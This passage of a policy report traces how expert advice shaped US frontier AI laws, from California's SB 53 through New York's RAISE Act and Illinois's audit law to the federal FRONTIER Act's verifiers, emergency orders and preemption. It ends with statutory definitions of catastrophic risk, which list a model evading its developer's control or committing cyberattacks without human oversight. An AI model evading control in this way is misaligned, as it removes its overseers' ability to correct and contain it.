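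The group wanted developers to disclose more about how they obtain training data, manage safety risks, protect their models from theft, and test models before release, and about how people use the models after release. In 2024, developers scored an average of only 31 percent for openness about their safety measures and 15 percent for openness about their models' effects on the world.

The group called independent assessment "essential", because thousands of outside researchers can find problems that a company's own staff miss. It observed that many companies' terms of service forbid this research, so a person who exposes a flaw risks losing access or being sued. It favoured a "safe harbour", a legal protection for people who test models in the public interest, like the one security researchers have when they look for software flaws. It did not ask the state to require audits.

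Existing whistleblower laws mostly protect employees who report illegal acts. A developer that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not be breaking any law, so the group suggested protecting people who report serious risks in good faith. It also asked legislators to consider covering contractors.

The group proposed an incident reporting system in which developers would have to report harmful events and users could do so voluntarily. It suggested starting with a short, precise list of harms, because a long list might overwhelm officials with trivial reports. Officials could extend the list as they learned more. The group used aviation as one model, where confidentiality encourages people to report safety problems.

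### SB 53

Wiener rewrote an existing bill, SB 53, about three weeks after the final report. He announced that the new version was based on the group's recommendations, which is stronger evidence of influence than a resemblance between the bill and the report would be. The bill's sponsors were Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had also sponsored SB 1047, and the Secure AI Project, a newer non-profit that works on state AI laws. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

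The law has two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" also has annual revenue above $500 million, and most of the heavier duties apply only to these companies.

| Recommendation | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|
| Disclose safety and security practices | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year |
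| Disclose testing before release | Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model, and large ones must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk |
| Allow independent assessment of risks | No compulsory audit; large developers disclose whether they used outside evaluators |
| Protect researchers who test models in the public interest | No provision |
| Protect whistleblowers who report dangers as well as illegal acts | Protects employees who work on safety risks; large developers need an anonymous internal channel; contractors not covered |
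| Require incident reports from developers and accept them from users | Reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; members of the public may also report |
| Disclose sources of training data and how people use the models | No provision |
| Avoid relying on computation alone, and keep thresholds up to date | Computation, plus revenue for the heavier duties; yearly advice to legislators on updating the definitions |

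Wiener followed the group most closely on incident reporting and published safety practices. Leaving out training data matters less than leaving out a safe harbour, because California had already passed a separate law on training data in 2024. Without a safe harbour, outside researchers still depend on each company's permission.

Legislators added compulsory audits to the bill in July 2025 but removed them before the final vote, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The July text also required developers to publish risk assessments for models they used only inside the company. The final law instead requires large developers to send summaries of these assessments to the state's emergency-services office.

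### Better advice or a weaker bill?

The experts may have succeeded where SB 1047's sponsors failed because they made the proposal workable. Newsom had asked for a policy based on evidence, and they gave him one he could sign without seeming to reverse himself. Their advice also settled practical questions, such as who should report an incident and how long the first list of harms should be.

It is also possible that Wiener simply weakened the proposal until companies could accept it. SB 53 does not make developers liable for catastrophic harm, require a shutdown capability, make cloud companies monitor their customers, or create a board. Anthropic endorsed the bill a few weeks before Newsom signed it. CSIS finds the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills have failed and those closest to existing industry practice have become law.

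These explanations overlap. The group did not recommend the duties that companies had disliked most, so following its advice meant dropping those duties. Most of what it recommended was already in SB 1047, including published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

Cases in which the experts and the companies wanted different things are more revealing. The group considered independent assessment essential, but legislators removed the audit requirement amid industry opposition. This is imperfect evidence, since the group had not asked for compulsory audits and some respondents had warned it that auditing lacked agreed standards. The revenue threshold is a clearer example. The group advised against defining developers by general measures of company size, because a small firm can build a powerful model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. Legislators used revenue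 anyway, which exempts small firms with powerful models from the heavier duties.

Newsom's stated reasons do not fit the first explanation well either. He had complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, but then signed SB 53, whose main duties apply to an even narrower set of developers. An earlier version of SB 53 would have had the attorney general tell legislators if smaller developers were creating a catastrophic risk. CSIS thinks this provision might have eased Newsom's concern, but the final law left it out.

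Still, a weaker bill was not enough by itself to win Newsom's signature. Wiener softened SB 1047 in August 2024, but Newsom vetoed it anyway, and several trade groups continued to oppose SB 53. By 2025, Newsom had a report from a working group of experts he had chosen, and companies' own tests were showing that their models might soon help people make biological weapons. Industry pressure probably explains most of what is missing from SB 53. The working group gave Newsom grounds for signing what remained.

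### Early compliance

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its publication duty was fairly easy for the leading developers to meet, because most had already published voluntary safety policies and descriptions of new models. The law turned these into legal commitments and set a minimum for what they must cover.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model the company itself rated a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's published framework required extra safeguards for such a model. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous.

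In the dispute, SB 53 allowed outsiders to compare what OpenAI had promised with what it did, and to point to a possible legal violation. But the law mostly holds a company to standards that it writes itself, so a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to promise less.

There is much less public evidence about the incident reports because the state keeps them confidential. Its emergency-services office does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. Until then, outsiders cannot tell how many incidents companies have reported or whether officials have acted on them.

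### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before Wiener had rewritten SB 53. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it, and Encode campaigned for it. An early version required outside audits and protected whistleblowers. The version that passed did neither, but it still barred developers from releasing a model in New York if doing so created an "unreasonable" risk of catastrophic harm, a prohibition that SB 53 never included.

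Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed on changes, which the legislature passed in a second bill in 2026. The changes removed the ban on risky releases and replaced most of the original text with provisions modelled on California's. New York also adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold in place of one based on training costs. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

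New York's law still differs from California's in some ways, such as giving developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and requiring large ones to keep the state informed about who owns them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The California experts influenced New York mostly indirectly, through the text of SB 53, and not all of their advice carried over. New York did not restore the whistleblower protection that they had recommended and California had enacted. CSIS calls this a missed opportunity, because such protection costs little and can give early warning of a problem.

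The same people often worked on several of these texts. CSIS notes that legislators in different states coordinated, and that many of the same non-profits, some funded by the same donors, took part in both the state bills and the European code of practice. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, was also a vice-chair for the European code. The similarity of the laws is therefore weak evidence that each state reached the same conclusion independently.

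### Illinois and outside audits

Illinois adopted the independent audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act otherwise closely follows the two earlier laws, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also lists stronger internal reporting for whistleblowers and a ban on local AI rules as additions.

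The idea of audits did not come from the California group, which noted in its June 2025 report that legislators in Illinois and New York were already considering them. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, had also proposed audits in an *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. That act also included rules to protect children from chatbots, which SB 315 left out.

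The Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, promoted the audit duty. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, complained that AI companies "grade their own homework", according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. He also told legislators that three leading developers had found that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon.

Opponents mostly attacked the lack of standards for auditors. John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, said nothing in the first version would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of smaller AI companies, objected to the cost for start-ups with few lawyers. That objection is hard to reconcile with the $500 million threshold, though the network replied that fast-growing companies would soon reach it. It also said Illinois was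 undermining the standard the three states were supposed to share.

*Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) attributes the bill's amendments to recommendations and requests from the Secure AI Project, Anthropic, the state emergency agency and Senate Republicans. The amendments clarified who could conduct an audit, what it should examine and how auditors must protect company secrets. They also made clear that the law gives private citizens no right to sue. According to Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, Didech said he kept the audits because specialist firms and large accounting companies could already do the work. The bill passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0.

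Anthropic and OpenAI both supported SB 315, so leading developers were willing to accept more in 2026 than California had required of them in 2025. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told WIRED that the company now aimed to get a series of similar state laws passed. SB 315 suited that plan because it would be a third law based on the same text, even though it added audits. OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes, but Lehane later described that support as an oversight and said the company had never wanted the shield. The industry was divided over SB 315, and Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose partners include Google and Apple, asked legislators to reject it.

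By December 2026, only California's law was in force:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, later amended | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Disclose any use of outside evaluators | Disclose any use of outside evaluators | Every year |
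| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $3 million after the first | $3 million after the first |

Congress could still override all three state laws. Pritzker said he would have preferred federal legislation, but that many people in Washington were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

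The delay until 2028 gives auditors about a year and a half from the bill's passage to prepare, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* states that auditors must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflict of interest. Wisor expects developers to hire one of the four largest accounting firms, or possibly a research organisation such as METR. The accounting firms have long checked whether companies follow their own procedures, but METR knows far more about what the models can do.

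Either kind of auditor will mainly judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. Illinois does not cap the risk a model may pose, so a developer with an undemanding safety framework could pass. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, supported SB 315 as progress but worried that such modest standards might become the long-term norm.

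## How did outside groups change the federal frontier AI bills of 2026?

Congress could copy the state laws on frontier models, override them, or do both. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wanted to do both. In 2025, he had supported a proposal to block most state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. He then spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, in return for real duties on AI developers. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually agreed. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, reports that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model helped persuade her.

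On 4 June 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues published the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that covered worker training, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists 12 bipartisan bills whose text the draft used. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) had endorsed versions of two of them in 2024, the Expanding AI Voices Act and the NSF AI Education Act. On 23 July, the same six members introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which kept the central provisions on frontier models and left out both measures FAS had endorsed.

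### The bargain in the June draft

Under the June draft, large developers would have had to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, and report serious incidents within 15 days and imminent dangers within 24 hours. They would also have had to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body, to assess their risk controls twice a year. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would have moved out of the standards agency NIST and become the regulator that licensed the IVOs. The draft authorised $100 million a year for the centre, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*.

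In return, states would have lost the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Both this preemption and the federal duties on transparency and audits would have expired after three years.

Outside experts had influenced the draft before anyone could comment on it. Bullock found that the drafters had taken some of the transparency provisions almost word for word from California's SB 53. Some of the California working group's ideas therefore reached Congress through that law.

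### The dispute over preemption

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, ran advertisements in Massachusetts that week urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson, said the draft would turn the state laws from a floor into a "federal ceiling". A commission of House Democrats came out against the draft within hours of its release.

Two weeks later, more than 100 organisations, including trade unions, musicians' groups and child-safety campaigns, asked congressional leaders to reject the draft. The signatories of Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) included the Alliance for Secure AI and Economic Security California Action, a sponsor of SB 53. They wrote that Congress had already refused twice to block state AI laws, in the 2025 Senate vote and in that year's defence bill.

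The sponsors had said that states could still regulate how companies deploy AI. The signatories thought the distinction between deployment and development would fail in practice, because the main way to stop a model from doing something dangerous is to train it differently. If a state forbids AI systems to help people build biological weapons, the developer has to train its model differently, and can then argue that the law regulates development. Critics of a California child-safety bill had already made a similar argument. The signatories added that companies would not need to win such cases, because a state attorney general with a small budget might give up rather than spend years in court against a very rich opponent. They wanted Congress to set minimum standards and let states go further.

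Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption clause made it harmful overall. He expected courts to consider a state law's practical effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court overturned a California rule on selling pig meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which Congress had reserved for the federal government. By similar reasoning, the June draft might have overridden a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material.

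Bullock suggested that Congress override state laws only in the areas where the federal bill replaced them: transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. He thought most of the AI safety groups opposing the draft would then support it or stay neutral, and that child-safety advocates might do the same.

### What changed by July

| | June discussion draft | July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
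| State laws overridden | Those "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | Those on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |
| Expiry of preemption | After three years | None |
| Outside checks | A licensed IVO for large developers, twice a year | A yearly audit for large developers, plus a licensed IVO for the very largest |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
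| Regulator | CAISI, with $100 million a year | A new under secretary of commerce, with no budget specified |
| Response to an imminent catastrophic risk | IVO refers the case to attorneys general | IVO refers the case to the commerce secretary, who can suspend the model |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for reporting violations of federal law | No provision |

The preemption clause in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers the three subjects Bullock had named. On those subjects, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. States would keep their general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, laws protecting children and control over government purchases. The Texas ban would probably survive, and so would California's law on disclosing training data, which Trahan's office had said the June draft would override.

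The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause is meant to displace. But the sponsors did not define "new", so a state might argue that a law already in force imposes nothing new.

The narrower clause may also let states ban unreasonably risky releases, which is one of their strongest options. New York dropped its ban, but a state could perhaps still enact one, because such a ban is not a duty to disclose, hire an auditor or report an incident. A state licence for frontier models would be harder to defend, because the clause covers any certification or approval that a developer must obtain before release.

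The July clause covers far fewer laws than the June draft, but it is harsher on states in one way because it has no expiry date. Congress would have to pass another statute to give states back their powers. Bullock had warned that the June draft might lock in rules written for 2026 while AI kept improving.

### Who can take credit?

The sponsors acknowledged help from outside groups, which is good evidence that those groups caused some of the changes. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying* credits seven weeks of "stakeholder feedback" with narrowing the preemption and sharpening the rules on auditing and reporting. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, also thanked "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). These acknowledgements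 are stronger evidence of influence than the resemblance between FAS's 2024 memo and the incident-reporting bill.

Neither office said which group had asked for which words. On preemption, Bullock's essay, published about a month before the bill, is the closest match. But the three subjects are also the ones the bill regulates, so the sponsors' lawyers could have reached the same list without him. The signatories of the June letter wanted no preemption at all and did not get it. The letter and ARI's advertisements may still have given the sponsors a political reason to adopt narrower wording.

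The July bill requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", a phrase that also appears in Illinois's SB 315. The Secure AI Project had promoted the audit duty in Illinois, so its idea probably reached the federal bill through the state law, although the federal drafters may never have spoken to the group.

NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, complained about the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and the danger to trade secrets. The July bill limits the IVO requirement to the largest developers and lets a developer restrict the notes and copies its yearly auditor may take. These changes suit the companies NetChoice represents, but neither sponsor attributed them to the group, and Illinois legislators had also added protections for company secrets.

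The shorter reporting deadline has no named source either. The sponsors may simply have replaced California's standard with the stricter one in New York and Illinois.

The July bill moved away from what the experts wanted on whistleblowers, as it contains no protections of its own for them. Bullock had asked the sponsors to protect employees who report a serious danger even if nobody has broken the law, and wrote that Trahan's office seemed open to this. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the omission. The sponsors may have left these protections out because they kept only the parts of the June draft that concerned the Commerce Department. California's protections would probably survive, since they do not clearly fall within any of the three subjects reserved for federal law.

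Several groups that had criticised the June draft welcomed the new version. Bullock now called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which had campaigned for the state laws, said the sponsors had taken feedback seriously. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on how to audit AI developers, said the same. Trahan's office chose which comments to publish, so they are not a fair sample of opinion, but all three supporters also mentioned remaining problems.

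The outside groups' role fits the theory that lobbyists mostly help legislators do what they already want. Before the public debate began, Trahan and Obernolte had decided to write a frontier AI law. They needed wording that both could defend, and a lawyer's explanation of how courts would read one phrase helped them more than a general argument about AI risk.

### The idea of regulatory markets

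The academic idea behind the IVO dates from 2019, when the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. They doubted that governments could write detailed rules quickly enough to keep up with the technology. A government would instead decide what outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to meet its targets.

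Fathom took up this approach and campaigned for it. In 2025, it backed a California bill, SB 813, that would have given developers some protection in lawsuits if they passed a private body's checks. The bill did not become law. Virginia has since passed a law telling state officials to study whether a system of independent verification organisations would work, according to DLA Piper.

Fathom is a plausible source of the federal provision because it briefed congressional staff six months before the June draft and has promoted the same kind of organisation under the same name. But the sponsors did not credit Fathom when they introduced the bill, and Illinois legislators were also working on outside audits that spring.

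Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, defended the FRONTIER Act in much the same terms as the original theory. He argued that nobody can write perfect rules for AI in advance, and that a "competitive market of independent verifiers" could keep up with the technology better than a fixed statute. The bill lets verifiers propose their own methods, but the government must approve these before the verifiers start work.

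### From licence to government order

The FRONTIER Act's most demanding checks apply only to the very largest developers, a group it defines by revenue and spending on AI. For these companies, the process would work as follows:

1. **Licence.** An organisation that wants to become an IVO submits a plan describing its tests, methods, staff and subcontractors. The under secretary of commerce for AI security may license it only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.
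2. **Access.** The developer hires a licensed IVO and gives it the records, systems and staff access that it reasonably needs, without redactions. The developer may impose narrow security rules, and the IVO must describe any important limit on its work in its report.
3. **Assessment.** At least every six months, the IVO judges whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. It must also look at models that the company uses only internally. The government and the developer receive the report at the same time.
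4. **Response.** The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done, or plans to do, about any recommended changes. The IVO then has seven days to say whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer must send the government the IVO's opinion and publish a redacted copy of the report.
5. **Referral.** If the IVO finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.
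6. **Order.** The secretary may suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after making a new finding.

The under secretary can act before the next report. After a serious incident, for example, the under secretary could order an extra assessment or have someone repeat an IVO's tests to check the results. The secretary can also issue an order without a referral.

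Anyone who breaks an order could pay up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could bring ten years in prison. The order would also cover models the developer made by modifying the original, so a company could not escape it by fine-tuning a suspended model and renaming it.

The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary may skip this step if the danger is too urgent. The developer has ten days after a provisional order to ask for a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both sides use all their time, the secretary has five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. Courts generally cannot review the case until then, except on constitutional grounds. After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington.

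The emergency power may partly be a response to events in June, though neither sponsor's office said so. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock argued that the decision, whether or not it was wise, showed the need for a proper legal process. Under the FRONTIER Act, emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still try to avoid this limit by giving a different reason, such as a foreign-policy concern.

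### Who decides whether to release a model?

The signatories of the June letter had complained that the draft would not force any company to make its product safe or keep a dangerous one off the market. The July bill only partly addresses this. A developer must publish how it decides whether to release a model, but it still makes the decision. If an IVO finds the safeguards inadequate, the company can release the model anyway unless the secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk and intervenes.

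Bullock raised the same problem in June, when he asked for a clear penalty for developers that ignore an IVO's recommendations. Under the July bill, a developer could pay up to $1 million a day for refusing access, missing a deadline or misleading the government. It must also state in writing how it will respond to each report, but the bill sets no specific penalty for replying that it intends to do nothing.

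The sponsors only partly met Bullock's request to put a developer's duty to correct faults in the statute. The under secretary could write rules on when a developer must correct a fault, but Bullock had warned that courts have become sceptical of agencies that rely on broad grants of power.

Supporters accept that developers keep most of the control. Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the bill for building "audit-and-disclosure infrastructure" instead of having officials micromanage development. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment valued the insight into what companies do with unreleased models. On this view, regular reports would help officials recognise the rare cases in which they should intervene.

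The main weakness in this reply is that a safeguard can be inadequate without a catastrophe being imminent. An IVO might warn that a model's protections will probably fail within a year. That would be a good reason to delay the release, but the secretary might not be able to show that the danger was imminent.

### Can paid verifiers stay independent?

Developers would choose and pay their IVOs. Discussing the Illinois law, Bullock predicted that auditors chosen and paid this way would compete to cause their customers the least trouble, and that only the fear of a lawsuit after a disaster would stop companies from hiring the most lenient one. He thought federal rules on licensing and conflicts of interest could prevent this.

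The FRONTIER Act would add those rules but remove most of the legal risk for IVOs. Nobody could sue an IVO over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury resulting from wilful misconduct. The plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard of proof than most civil cases require. The bill would not give developers the same immunity.

This protection is reasonable in that a small research organisation could not pay damages for a disaster that killed thousands of people, and might refuse the work if it faced that risk. But IVOs would then answer mainly to the under secretary, who must revoke an IVO's licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards. Inadequate safeguards may be hard for the under secretary to spot, because catastrophes are rare and a lenient IVO could approve unsafe models for years before anything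 went wrong. In the theory of regulatory markets, the government needs a way to tell whether a regulator is good or just lucky. Repeating some of an IVO's tests would help, if the government has the staff to check the results.

Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether there are enough IVOs and whether they remain independent of the AI industry.

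### The office in charge

The June draft would have given the job to CAISI and authorised $100 million a year for it. The July bill would create an under secretary but authorises no specific budget. Large developers would pay fees, but these would cover only the cost of their registration. Congress could fund the office in a separate spending bill, though it has often given AI oversight less money than supporters wanted.

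The office would start with a heavy workload. Within 180 days, the under secretary would have to set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, write the licensing rules for IVOs, and define which changes to a model require a new risk assessment. The under secretary would also have limited independence, because the secretary of commerce would make the appointment and could issue or refuse an emergency order without the under secretary's agreement. In June, Bullock noted that the secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally seemed sceptical of concerns about AI safety.

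Bullock answered that even a weak start would be useful. Officials take years to learn how to run a complex regulatory programme, and the federal government may need one soon. A statute would let a later secretary act quickly if a new incident changed the politics. Federal officials also have more experience than any state in writing detailed technical rules. Bullock pointed out that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a brief, general safety plan, and that the state can do little to demand more. A federal regulator could set a minimum standard for those plans.

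### The gap between state and federal rules

The preemption clause in the July bill has no delayed start, so it would apply as soon as the president signed the bill, but most of the federal duties would begin later. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, when New York's law and most of Illinois's take effect, both states and California would probably lose the power to enforce their main rules on frontier developers. The under secretary would have until the end of June to write the federal regulations. Developers would not have to publish their federal safety plans or hire yearly auditors until January 2028. IVO assessments would start even later, because developers would have a year to hire an IVO after the under secretary licensed the first one able to take on work.

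Some federal duties would apply sooner. From the first day, developers would have to publish a report with each new frontier model, and the under secretary would have to set up the incident reporting system within 180 days. But for about a year, nobody could require a company to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk or fine it for breaking such a plan.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned in June that state laws could be overridden before their federal replacements were ready. Congress can override state laws in a single sentence, but developing good tests and training enough assessors takes years. In July, AVERI asked for the state laws to stay in force until the replacements were ready. The sponsors could do this by adding a start date to the preemption clause.

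States would keep some of their role. A state attorney general could opt in to receive incident and assessment reports, and could sue a developer for breaking the federal rules. If the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait. The June letter had called this kind of state enforcement legitimate, but said Congress should provide it without taking anything away from the states.

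### Other bills, and where they stand

A draft SAFE AI Act would limit the pace of AI development, which the FRONTIER Act does not attempt. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat who is behind a MONITOR Act, argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the law should require every AI company to have independent monitors inside it. The monitors would evaluate risks, report them and ensure transparency.

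Schiff's monitors would work inside the company, so they could notice a problem on the day it appeared, sooner than an IVO that reports twice a year. The FRONTIER Act aims for something similar by requiring IVOs to monitor continuously and to report within seven days of finding that an earlier conclusion no longer holds. However, monitors who see the same colleagues every day may become reluctant to report them.

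The proposals also differ on who could stop a release. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could do so in an emergency. Schiff's description gives monitors the job of informing others, not the power to block a model. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence would go much further than either by requiring a federal department to approve each advanced system before its release.

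None of these proposals has become law. The Great American AI Act was a discussion draft, and its sponsors moved the central frontier provisions into the FRONTIER Act. The House sent that bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed it still pending there in early September. Trahan has since prepared another revision. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

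## What changes when a feared catastrophe is given a legal definition?

Someone drafting a law on AI catastrophes has to specify how many people would have to die, what the AI would have to do and which company would be responsible. People who warn of a catastrophe can leave these details open, but a company needs them to know whether it must file a report, and a court needs them to decide whether the company broke the law by not filing one.

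American drafters have settled on similar answers, partly by copying one another. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) describes the June discussion draft as a way to "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and the July FRONTIER Act kept much of their wording. In the U.S. House of Representatives' text of that bill, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

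- giving help that is not publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and from lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in share prices, however large, does not count as property damage.

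### The thresholds compared

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Damage | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Listed causes | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes with little human oversight; other harms of similar gravity | Help with the same weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes without human oversight; evading control | Essentially as in SB 53 | Essentially as in SB 53 | As in SB 53, plus help with cyber weapons |
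| Training computation | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Size of company | No test, but the model had to cost over $100 million to train | Any; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Any; heavier duties in two tiers set by revenue and AI spending |

SB 1047's last category, other harms of similar gravity, would have left a judge to decide what qualified. Later drafters replaced it with a closed list and added a casualty threshold. FRONTIER's drafts give no reason for setting it at 50, and New York's legislature originally chose 100. CSIS traces the computation threshold to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. That threshold is about five times the estimated computation used to train GPT-4.

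### Why drafters count computation and money

Nobody knows how dangerous a model is until somebody has built and tested it, but its developer needs to know the rules before then. Drafters therefore use quantities that a company can measure in advance, such as training computation. Developers have this figure in their plans and records, and models trained with more computation have generally been more capable.

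A computation threshold can fail as a substitute for danger because better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less computation. A small model trained on a larger one's answers can also gain much of the larger model's skill. FRONTIER's drafters closed one gap by counting the computation a developer uses for later fine-tuning. They did not count the computation a model uses while it is working, although some models perform much better when they have longer to reason. A model could also cross the threshold and be harmless.

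The under secretary of commerce who would administer FRONTIER must review the thresholds at least every two years, but may only raise them. Yet the bill also tells the under secretary to take account of advances in algorithms, which are a reason to lower the computation threshold. If a model trained with 10²⁵ operations could help someone build a biological weapon, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it. CSIS points out that the European Union starts from a lower threshold and lets officials designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk.

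Revenue shows whether a company can afford lawyers and auditors, so drafters use it to spare small firms. But it is a poor guide to danger when a company has little to sell and investors fund its work. Spending on AI is a better measure of effort, and it keeps a bank or supermarket that trains one model out of the upper tiers. However, that spending includes security and evaluation, so a developer that spends more on safety moves closer to the threshold for heavier duties.

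FRONTIER classifies developers by their total revenue and total AI spending over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The totals include affiliates so that a company can't stay below the thresholds by splitting into smaller ones. Read literally, the definition of an affiliate covers only companies where one controls the other, or both share an owner, "through an intermediary". A directly owned subsidiary might not count, which is probably a drafting error.

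### Two developers with the same model

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have each trained a model with 3×10²⁶ operations. Over the past three years, Alder has earned $6 billion and spent $12 billion on AI. Birch has earned $40 million. Both are frontier developers because they used more than 10²⁶ operations to train their models, and Alder is also a very large frontier developer.

| Duty under the July FRONTIER Act | Alder | Birch |
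|---|---|---|
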